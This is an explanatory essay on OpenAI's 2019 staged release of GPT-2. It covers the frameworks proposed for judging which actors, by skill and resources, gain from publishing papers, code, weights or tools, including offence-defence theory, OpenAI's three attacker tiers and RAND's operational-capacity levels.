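# Measuring what different actors can do with published AI models: the problem raised by GPT-2's staged release

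## The GPT-2 release and the two things OpenAI needed to measure

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI, an AI research company, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, and studied the effects between releases, an approach it called staged release.

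The decision depended on two things that OpenAI did not know and nobody had measured. The first was how capable the actors who might use the model were. An actor could be any person, group, company or state, such as a prankster, a spammer, a propaganda office, a student or a rival laboratory. The second was how much of the published material each actor could turn into something that worked.

### What GPT-2 was, and what a release can contain

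A program that predicts the next word can write a passage by picking a likely word to follow the user's opening, adding it to the text and predicting again. Given two sentences about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 produced a news story that featured an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz and described the unicorns as having four horns. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's February announcement, reported that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects covered heavily on the web, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

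*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains how OpenAI built GPT-2. The researchers gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, on which they trained a neural network. A neural network consists of many numbers, called parameters or weights, which the training procedure adjusts as the network learns to predict text. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The method was largely the one used for GPT on a bigger scale, so other laboratories already knew most of it.

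*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes a trained model as the sum of code, data and compute, the computing power used in training. For GPT-2, the data was openly available on the web, and Shevlane put the cost of renting the compute from a cloud provider at roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

The sum shows why some parts of a release give away much more than others. Someone who has only the paper must still write the code, collect the text and pay for the training. Published code saves the first step and a published dataset the second. Published weights make all three unnecessary because they are the trained model. They also allow fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate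 fake ones by star rating and product category. A ready-made tool requires the least from its user. In May 2019 a developer named Adam King put a GPT-2 model behind a website, where anyone with a browser could try it.

In February OpenAI published the paper, the code for generating text, and the weights of the smallest version. It withheld the dataset, the training code, and the larger versions.

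### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters in the four versions. It later acknowledged the error in the notes to its published code, but the original paper and most press reports from early 2019 give the old figures. The table lists both counts, along with Radford and colleagues' scores for each version on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage that people can finish only after reading a good stretch of context.

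| Release (2019) | Parameters, corrected | Parameters, early reports | LAMBADA accuracy | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | 46.0% | Paper, text-generation code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 55.5% | Samples of GPT-2 output for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 60.1% | Model-sharing agreement, technical report |
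| November | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | 1,542 million | 63.2% | A model that detects GPT-2 text |

In February, OpenAI listed the harms it had in mind (misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing) and described the partial release as an experiment that might turn out to be a mistake. It put less public stress on another reason. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic, because publication habits take years to change and it seemed better to start before the models became dangerous. OpenAI's staff also expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to frame the subject first. In January, Google researchers had published a related design and listed the generation of realistic long articles among its exciting applications.

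By May OpenAI was calling its policy "staged release", and it had begun to share the two largest versions privately with partners who worked on defences. It said that the factors it had considered before releasing the medium version included how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the model (rebuild it from what OpenAI had published), evidence of real-world use, and what experts could infer about uses that nobody could observe. OpenAI said that it remained uncertain about some of these, but it was confident that many actors could already train something like the medium version themselves, so releasing it would add little to what they could do.

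In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It still published the 774-million-parameter version, and announced that four universities and institutes were studying the full model. By November, the case for withholding it had weakened. OpenAI cited a Cornell survey in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, a difference too small to justify further delay. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. Other laboratories had already released larger models, and researchers working on detecting machine-written text needed the full model. OpenAI added that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release.

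In its February post, OpenAI had already conceded that some researchers had the skill to reproduce the result and publish it. It hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field time to talk. Whether that hope was reasonable depended on how many people and organisations could rebuild GPT-2, which OpenAI did not know. A company might be able to talk to all of them if there were only five organisations, but withholding the weights would achieve very little if five thousand students could do it. Looking back in November, OpenAI's staff wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication had proved difficult, and they called for decision frameworks to help others do it.

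### The argument of 2019

Researchers attacked the February decision at once. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, had called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, found the technology itself unremarkable. He had a point about the method, but the results were more mixed than either camp allowed. On a standard test that uses Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the best previous error score from 18.3 to 17.5, a small step of the kind researchers make every few months. On LAMBADA it cut the equivalent score from 99.8 to 8.6, a large improvement in the ability that makes long fake articles plausible. Shevlane thought the suspicion of hype was almost unavoidable. A laboratory that warns of a new and dangerous ability is also claiming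 to have invented it, and AI researchers guard credit jealously.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized how OpenAI handled the release, whatever the motives behind it. It objected that OpenAI had given some journalists access to the full model before the announcement while shutting academics out, and had published a bulleted list of risks instead of a proper risk assessment. The group also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw until the vendor has fixed it, but nobody can issue a similar fix for people's tendency to believe what they read.

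A second objection was that withholding the full model was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough compute could reproduce the results in a month or two. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, agreed in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that others would soon rebuild whatever OpenAI held back. He also argued that openness was a defence. Fake photographs fool few people now, he wrote, because everyone has heard of Photoshop, and the same would happen with fake text if the public saw enough of it. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He feared that cheap machine-written comments would simulate public support for any cause, but he granted that the large corporations and governments with most to gain from this could pay for their own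 model.

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said in a discussion covered by VentureBeat that withholding the model hurts students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the fewest resources, while doing little to stop malicious people from replicating the work. If true, this is a strong objection, because the restriction falls on the wrong people. But it depends on the people who would misuse GPT-2 having more skill and money than the students who would study it, and nobody had checked that. It is probably true of a state propaganda agency, but much less obvious for a small-time spammer, who may not have $25,000 or know how to train a neural network.

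OpenAI's defenders mostly did not claim that GPT-2 was very dangerous. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, research scientists at the company, said in the same discussion that they were being cautious because they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, people in AI policy largely welcomed the decision as a first step towards publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Crootof (2019) argued that a laboratory can delay publication but cannot reverse it. She acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and that a strict rule of precaution would paralyse useful research. By October she could point to others who had followed OpenAI's example, including the start-ups Hugging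 Face and AI21 Labs.

The argument from norms depends least on measurement, since it would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless. But it only postpones the problem, because a field that has agreed to be careful with dangerous models still needs a way to tell which models are dangerous, and in whose hands.

### A dinner in March

Early in March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, held a dinner with OpenAI where guests worked through a similar decision. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Each group of guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made a breakthrough with possible malicious uses. The breakthrough was video synthesis for some groups, and the automatic discovery of software flaws or a model for conversation and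 reading comprehension for others. Each group had to decide whether to publish a package of paper, code, training data and trained model.

The panels raised considerations that are still the usual ones. They asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and whether it would come from central institutions or individuals. They doubted that any single laboratory could keep a result from the world for good, and thought it more realistic to consider what defenders could do with a delay of months or years. Many thought it easier to steer a project at the design stage than to suppress it once it was finished. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote that a review should ask what resources attackers would need, but did not suggest how a panel would find the answer.

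Afterwards the organisers polled 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. A significant group favoured each of three approaches: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted circles. The organisers did not publish the counts. The researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, it should adopt common rules rather than let each laboratory invent its own.

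### The model's capability and the actor's

Much of the disagreement over GPT-2's release came from confusing model capability with actor capability. Model capability is what a model can do when used skillfully. Actor capability is what a person or group can do with its own skill, staff, money, data and hardware. Both affect a release's usability, which is how far a given actor can turn it into a working result.

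One of OpenAI's findings shows how easily the two can be confused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got synthetic propaganda for each. In November OpenAI summed this up as a finding that extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse. The experiment showed that the model could produce such text when academics working in partnership with OpenAI fine-tuned it, but it didn't test whether any extremist group had a member able and willing to do the same work. The Cornell survey has the same limit, because it measured how readers judge the text but not who could produce it. The opposite error is just as easy, since a model may look alarming on every test and still change nothing for a government that could have trained its own.

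Since 2019, researchers have tried to measure the missing quantities in several ways. Theorists have worked out which actors gain from a publication and which would have had the knowledge anyway, and analysts have sorted actors into tiers by skill and resources. Replications of GPT-2 and its successors have recorded what it took to reproduce them. Other researchers test how much each new model adds to what was already available, or run trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. Companies and investigators watch for misuse after release, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it monitored online forums. Others study who gets access and what they do with it, which matters more now that some developers, in 2026, reserve their strongest models for vetted users. Where none of these methods applies, researchers rely on expert estimates.

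## Theory: which actors gain from a publication

A publication adds to what an actor can do only if the actor is able to use it and would not otherwise have had the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework on those two conditions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, partly in response to the argument over GPT-2. They asked when a publication helps attackers, who would misuse a technology, more than it helps defenders, who try to prevent the misuse. In international relations, the "offence-defence balance" is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Scholars have mostly applied the term to technologies such as the machine gun, while Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to a piece of knowledge.

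The framework covers deliberate misuse. It leaves out wider effects, such as unemployment or military instability, and the ordinary benefits of open science. A laboratory could therefore conclude that a paper would help attackers more than defenders and still be right to publish it.

### What an attacker gains

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for cases where an attacker would have the knowledge even without the publication. The more likely this is, the less the publication matters. An attacker might discover the knowledge independently, which depends on who has the expertise and resources. In some fields, only people who would never misuse the knowledge could produce it, while in others the attackers include world-class experts. Attackers might also learn it from each other, so one discovery could reach many of them. Finally, another research group might publish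 it. Shevlane and Dafoe list this last route but do not count it, which is the most disputable step in their framework.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, because many others have less talent and compute. They accept that some hostile states may employ researchers who could produce the published knowledge themselves. They add that a range of actors may be able to recreate a model from a paper, though very few outside the research community could have come up with its ideas.

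It is hard to find out directly whether attackers already know something. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), which studied when a government should release information that terrorists could use, suggested two rough tests: whether a casual observer would notice the weakness, and whether a directed internet search turns it up. Anyone could see that trains carried volatile chemicals close to the US capital, so discussing the fact told terrorists little. But if airport swabs missed a certain class of explosive, terrorists would need substantial research to find out, so the government would do better to keep quiet. These tests work less well for AI, because a search will show whether a model's weights are public but not whether some group has trained a similar model in private.

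The attacker must also be able to find, understand and use what researchers publish. Shevlane and Dafoe call this ability absorption and application capacity. It depends partly on whether would-be attackers follow the research, and on how much the researchers disclose and how clearly. It also depends on how much the attacker must add to the publication to cause harm, which ranges from nothing to a large investment in equipment and know-how. Finally, knowledge meant for one side may also help the other. A forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a system that detects fake text. But knowledge that helps attackers doesn't always help defenders. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

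Management researchers had already studied this ability in companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cited, students who had learned one programming language, Pascal, picked up another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In a firm, one well-informed employee may not be enough, because the others need some background to understand what that person reports, and hired experts take time to become useful. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it can no longer tell which developments matter.

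If the same is true of attackers, a fraud ring cannot learn to use a machine learning paper just by hiring one graduate. This applies less as the published item becomes easier to use. In Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case, outside knowledge takes no special expertise to absorb, so a firm's own research makes no difference to how much it can absorb. For the fraud ring, a website that writes fake reviews on request would be such a case.

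Cohen and Levinthal also argued that the abilities to absorb and create knowledge develop similarly. If so, the actors best able to use a paper are also the most likely to have produced its contents on their own.

### The Goldilocks zone

It follows that the most capable actors usually gain little. Shevlane and Dafoe locate the largest gains in a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who can use a publication but could not have produced its content themselves. They present the idea with diagrams, and a subtraction expresses it. For an actor of capability c, let u(c) be the chance that the actor can get a working result if the item is public, and h(c) the chance that it would have had an equivalent result anyway. Then

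gain(c) = u(c) − h(c).

Both chances rise with capability, but the chance of use, u, rises earlier, because using something is easier than discovering it. Both are close to zero at the lowest capability and close to one at the highest, so the gain is small at either end. The gain peaks where the two curves are rising equally fast. Beyond that point, extra capability adds more to the chance of independent discovery than to the chance of use.

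Shevlane and Dafoe describe two limiting cases. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge. Here h is almost zero for every attacker, so the gain is u(c) and the zone extends to the top of the scale. The "script kiddie" case takes its name from a hackers' insult for people who run other people's programs because they can't write their own. When a working program for exploiting a software flaw is public, almost anyone can use it, so u is close to one across the scale. The gain is then 1 − h(c), and attackers at the bottom of the scale gain the most.

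An AI release usually includes several items, and each helps a different range of actors. A strong scientific insight matters most to capable actors who fell just short of finding it themselves. Code matters more to weaker actors, because capable ones could write their own from the paper. Weights matter to actors who cannot pay for training, and they matter more as training gets more expensive.

The following table uses invented numbers to show how the peak moves. It covers three attackers, of low, middle and top capability, and three forms in which a laboratory might publish the same text-generating model. Each cell gives the attacker's chance of getting a working result from the published item, minus the chance of having one anyway, which is 0.01 for the low attacker, 0.10 for the middle attacker and 0.90 for the top attacker.

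| What the laboratory publishes | Low actor's gain | Middle actor's gain | Top actor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.30 − 0.10 = **0.20** | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Weights | 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29 | 0.80 − 0.10 = **0.70** | 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07 |
| Ready-made tool | 0.90 − 0.01 = **0.89** | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 |

The middle actor gains most from a release of paper and code, or of weights, while the low actor gains most from a ready-made tool. The top actor gains almost nothing from any of these, although it is the most likely to succeed with all of them. Judging the danger of a release by who could do the most with it would therefore focus on the wrong actor.

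In the table, going from paper and code to weights raises the middle actor's chance by 0.50 and the low actor's by 0.25. Going from weights to a tool raises the middle actor's chance by only 0.15 but the low actor's by 0.60. On these numbers, the website that Adam King built around GPT-2 in May 2019 would have helped an unskilled prankster more than the weights behind it.

The gains are differences in the chance of success, and ratios would give a different picture. The paper and code make the low actor five times as likely to succeed, but only raise its chance from 1% to 5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about added risk in general, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

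Ranking actors on a single scale of capability is a simplification, and a serious one for weights. A graduate student who knows how to train a language model but has no money to do it can use published weights. A fraud ring with money but no programmers needs a ready-made tool. The zone includes actors who gain from a publication whether their uses are good or bad, so a defender can be in it as easily as a spammer.

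### From published material to repeated misuse

An actor who could use a model may never try. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) looks more closely at what happens between publication and harm for machine-made audio, images, video and text. It distinguishes several hazards by which actors benefit.

A product hazard is software that someone can use directly for harm. It mostly helps people with minimal technical skill or too little motive to put in any effort, such as those who deceive others online for fun. A data hazard is detailed information or output, including models, training data and code. It helps actors who have some technical ability but no access to high-quality researchers. These two groups roughly correspond to the low and middle actors in the table.

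An attention hazard is research or publicity that draws people to a harmful idea, for example that criminals could clone a voice for a phone scam. It helps people, including highly capable ones, who had not realised that a new technology would serve their purposes. OpenAI's list of possible misuses in February 2019 was an attention hazard whether or not the company released the weights. Measures against one hazard can also make another worse. Researchers can limit an attention hazard by keeping quiet about misuse, but telephone companies may need some public alarm before they pay to make caller numbers harder to fake.

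Ovadya and Whittlestone then divide the path to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use. In the awareness stage, malicious actors must notice the capability and believe it can help them. A scammer who sees a use for voice cloning may still have to convince a superior that it is worth paying for. Groups that already use edited voice clips for political manipulation are more likely to notice a better method.

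Besides expertise, deployment requires someone who can apply the method, the ability to reproduce it from the available papers, models and code, and a way around any safeguards. Deployment is also easier if the new capability fits an existing routine. For example, an established phone-scam operation can use a synthetic voice without changing anything else, and the voice is more convincing in the United States because phone numbers there are easy to fake.

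Actors keep using a method only if they gain from it and can tell that they do. Scammers may drop a new technique because victims or platforms detect it too easily, or because the scammers cannot measure whether it works better than the old one.

This splits the single chance of use in the table into parts. The low actor's 0.30 chance of using published weights might be a 0.6 chance of noticing them multiplied by a 0.5 chance of getting them to work. If heavy press coverage raised the chance of noticing to 0.9, the chance of use would rise to 0.45, even with the same published files. Estimating harm would also require multiplying by the chance that the actor finds the technique worth repeating.

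The path also weakens the common inference that a capability is harmless because nobody has misused it yet. Face2Face, which changes a person's expression in a video in real time, had existed for three years by 2019 without anyone turning it into an easy product. Researchers could generate good synthetic faces for well over a year before websites offered them to everybody at a click. Someone setting up fake accounts then no longer needed photographs of real people, which a reverse image search can trace. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an access ratchet, because access that has widened rarely narrows again. If they are right, a laboratory learns most from an absence of misuse when it also knows how far along the path the capability is.

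### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe do not count publication by others, which has a large effect on the result. Suppose, in the invented example, that the laboratory estimates a 0.8 chance that a rival will soon publish equivalent weights. The middle actor's chance of having a working model without the laboratory's release then rises from 0.10 to 0.66 (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10), and its gain from that release falls from 0.70 to 0.14. OpenAI used this reasoning in 2019, when it cited the likelihood of replication as a reason for releasing the larger versions.

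A problem arises when both laboratories make this calculation. Each expects the other to publish, so each sees a gain of only 0.14, and both publish. The middle actor gains 0.70, most of which neither laboratory counted. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the same worry about companies that include competitors' expected systems in their baseline, since each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

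This is a good argument for a shared norm, but not a way to predict what one release will do. If the rival is certain to publish next week, holding back protects almost nobody and still keeps the model from students and defenders. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "defector problem" for the risk that some groups may ignore an agreement and gain an edge over those that keep it. A companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), treats the matter as a disagreement about how well restriction works. Sceptics expect another group to release the technology if the motive is strong enough. Others answer that a delay is still worth having if defenders use the time. On that view, restraint is useful only for the months before a rival publishes.

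Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This exclusion is harder to defend, because no norm adopted today can withdraw what is already public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the opposite view of models whose weights anyone can download, holding that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. The exclusion does guard against what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the slow drip problem, in which every paper is a small step beyond the last and no single step looks dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging a whole line of research instead. For example, some people in 2019 thought GPT-2 was harmless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but later models, including Salesforce's CTRL, let the user supply details such as a title.

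OpenAI has since adopted a policy between the two positions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes what it says about another developer releasing a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI recognises that such a release could raise the baseline risk and limit what its own safeguards achieve, but it commits to keeping them more protective than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

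An estimate of what a release will add should take into account material that is already public. A separate estimate should also include what others are predicted to publish, but those predictions deserve much more suspicion, especially when only a few laboratories could publish and they could talk to each other.

### Defenders, and the comparison with software flaws

The same two conditions apply to defenders, who gain nothing from a publication if they already had the insight or could not use it. For misuse on a large platform, the defender may be a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and may well have found the insight first. Publication can also warn defenders, which is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses but unnecessary when there is one obvious way to abuse it.

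Defenders then face obstacles that attackers don't. Someone has to work on a solution, and an adequate one may not exist if the weakness is built into the system rather than superficial, or if the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. The solution also has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code centrally, but replacing locks or changing social habits takes the cooperation of many people.

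Nearly all of these factors favour disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a repair, or patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers frequently install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw without help. Disclosing a flaw after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch therefore tends to favour defence.

Unlike software flaws, flaws in physical locks cannot be fixed by sending out a patch. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security followed that field's disclosure habits and published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of abandoning the master-key system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

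Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles flaws in locks more than flaws in software, because AI systems imitate people, which lets their users exploit how people deal with each other. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, a habit that is useful and hard to change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had made a similar point about fake text in 2019. Yet participants in the GPT-2 debate kept drawing comparisons with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated the model, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before a software flaw is disclosed.

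The usual reply is that fakes can be detected automatically, but the evidence for this was mixed. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, partly because such a model is also good at detecting it. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of the new examples. Detecting fake voices could mean monitoring telephone calls, which would be expensive and would sometimes flag real people as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

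Earlier work had shown that openness suits some defences and not others. The legal scholar Peter Swire began with two conflicting slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosure mainly helps defenders in the case of open-source software and mainly helps attackers in the case of military secrets. When it helps both a good deal, the problem is how to share information selectively, and when it helps neither, the information is effectively in the public domain.

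Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a hidden defense to a pit covered in leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but those who follow learn to walk around it. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program many times, so its secrets do not last. Unpublished weights are different because an outsider who wants an equivalent model has to pay for each attempt to train one. The slogan "no security through obscurity" is therefore little help in judging how long a laboratory can keep a model to itself.

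Shapiro and Siegel worked out how attackers' prior knowledge and defenders' response trade off when a government decides whether to publish a weakness. As an invented example, suppose that terrorists attack a site whenever they know of a weakness there, and succeed half the time. Publishing the weakness ensures that they know, but also leads the owner to make repairs that cut their success rate to 0.3. If there was a 0.8 chance that they already knew, publication lowers the chance of a successful attack from 0.40 to 0.30, and the government should publish. If that chance was only 0.2, publication raises the danger from 0.10 to 0.30. Publication breaks even when the chance that they already knew is 0.6, and better repairs would lower that threshold.

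They also criticised the habit of judging information by how few experts terrorists would need to exploit it, because this ignores how the information helps defenders. Their example is a US border system that identified visitors by fingerprints. Using public data on how well fingerprint readers perform, two researchers found that terrorists could evade the system by degrading their prints. The researchers also found that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints improved the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked.

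Even for software, disclosure does measurable harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. This is evidence that attackers learn from what researchers publish. The size of the effect can't be carried over to AI, because the attackers and the skills they need are different.

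### The probabilities that nobody had measured

Later authors have mostly kept the framework but disagreed about how to apply it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies it to large general-purpose models and concludes that openly releasing them favours offence more than openly releasing ordinary software does. One reason is that when a developer fixes a flaw in an open model, the fix reaches only the users who adopt it, so many copies may keep the flaw. The report calls this conclusion tentative because many factors affect the balance between offence and defence.

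*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticises that report's section on cyberattacks for giving no evidence that open models had contributed to incidents by helping people write malware, for not comparing these models with what attackers could get from the internet or from closed models, and for not analysing the resources of the most worrying attackers. These gaps correspond to the terms in the subtraction: the chance of use, the chance of having the capability anyway, and the kind of actor to whom both apply.

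*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" may refer to the extent of damage, the difficulty of attacking, or the likelihood of conflict, and argues that a single measure is probably neither feasible nor desirable. This objection is weaker against Shevlane and Dafoe's account of attackers, because the chance that a particular actor gets a particular result is well defined. It does apply to their final weighing of harm against protection. A release might make fraud slightly easier for thousands of people and detection much easier for three companies, and their framework has no common unit for comparing the two.

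Shevlane and Dafoe's factors don't come with numbers, so they can show that a ready-made tool shifts the gains towards less capable actors, but not how far, or whether the shift is enough to matter. Swire's model had the same limitation. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review of a draft, called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranked its factors high or low without giving numbers.

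Small errors in the inputs can also change the answer. In the table, the low actor's gain overtakes the middle actor's when the laboratory offers a tool, by 0.89 to 0.85. If the middle actor's chance of having the model anyway were 0.05 instead of 0.10, its gain would be 0.90 and the peak would stay with the middle actor. Nobody in 2019 could have told a chance of 0.05 from one of 0.10. In 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools, as estimating h requires. Adding up the gains would also require the number of actors at each level and some idea of what they want.

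The theorists suggested a few observable signs of an actor's ability to use published research. Cohen and Levinthal used research spending as a measure of a firm's capacity to absorb knowledge. Shapiro and Siegel looked at a terrorist group's size and whether it had a safe haven. They noted that small underground groups such as the Weather Underground had negligible research ability, while al Qaeda in 1990s Afghanistan could assign people to basic research. A spam operation publishes no research budget and needs no training camp, so anyone judging what it could do with a language model has to find other signs of its skill and resources.

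## Classification: ranking actors by skill and resources

Analysts often sort actors into a few ranks by skill and resources, then reason about what a typical member of each rank could do. OpenAI used this method for GPT-2 in 2019. Computer security specialists had already been using it for years, with more detailed scales.

### OpenAI's three tiers

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied the full GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided malicious actors into three tiers. They drew on conversations with security experts and with policymakers in defence and intelligence, on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and on their own tests of what the model could do.

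The lowest tier consists of people with little skill and few resources, who may have an ideological cause or may just be curious. The example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter whose replies depended on what users had said to it. Without any programming, internet trolls fed it offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets, and Microsoft removed it and apologised. Solaiman and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work on GPT-2, because OpenAI had already trained it and published no interface through which strangers could add data. An unskilled user could still give it malicious prompts, or a long opening passage that steers the rest of the output.

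Actors in the middle tier have moderate programming skills and resources, and are able and willing to build a malicious product such as a web spam tool. They could use GPT-2 to produce fake news articles or run spambots on forums. By November, developers had already built and shared open-source interfaces that let people run GPT-2 through bots on Reddit and Discord. These bots had innocent uses, but malicious groups organise on the same platforms. Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless saw minimal immediate risk, because fitting such a tool into a working operation takes time.

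The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", the security profession's term for skilled, well-funded, often state-backed groups that pursue long-term aims. Solaiman and colleagues considered them the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. OpenAI left tracking them to governments and specialist companies.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers. They reasoned that motivated actors could replicate GPT-2 even if OpenAI published nothing more, so withholding the weights would do little to stop a state. The middle tier could write software around a published model, and the low tier could use that software. Together, these two tiers roughly make up the Goldilocks zone.

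The tiers have no numerical thresholds. "Moderate programming skills and resources" could describe a student with a laptop or a marketing firm with forty engineers, although only the firm could easily pay $50,000 to train its own GPT-2. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019), published the same month, does not put all states at the top. It divides actors into established, emerging and opportunistic, and its emerging category includes some nation-states alongside criminal organisations, because anyone can now obtain sophisticated tools from commercial, criminal and open sources.

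### Scales from computer security

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND worked out how an AI company could stop thieves from copying its weights. The defences needed depend on the thief, so RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues reused these definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study of how to protect research ideas.

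| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, access to the organisation | Well-known criminal group, disgruntled employee |
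| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

The scale ranks operations, so one group can appear at several levels. A capable gang that sends the same attack to thousands of targets counts as OC2, but may count as OC3 when it spends months on one victim. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of cases. An operation's rank therefore depends on how much the actor cares about the target as well as what the actor can do.

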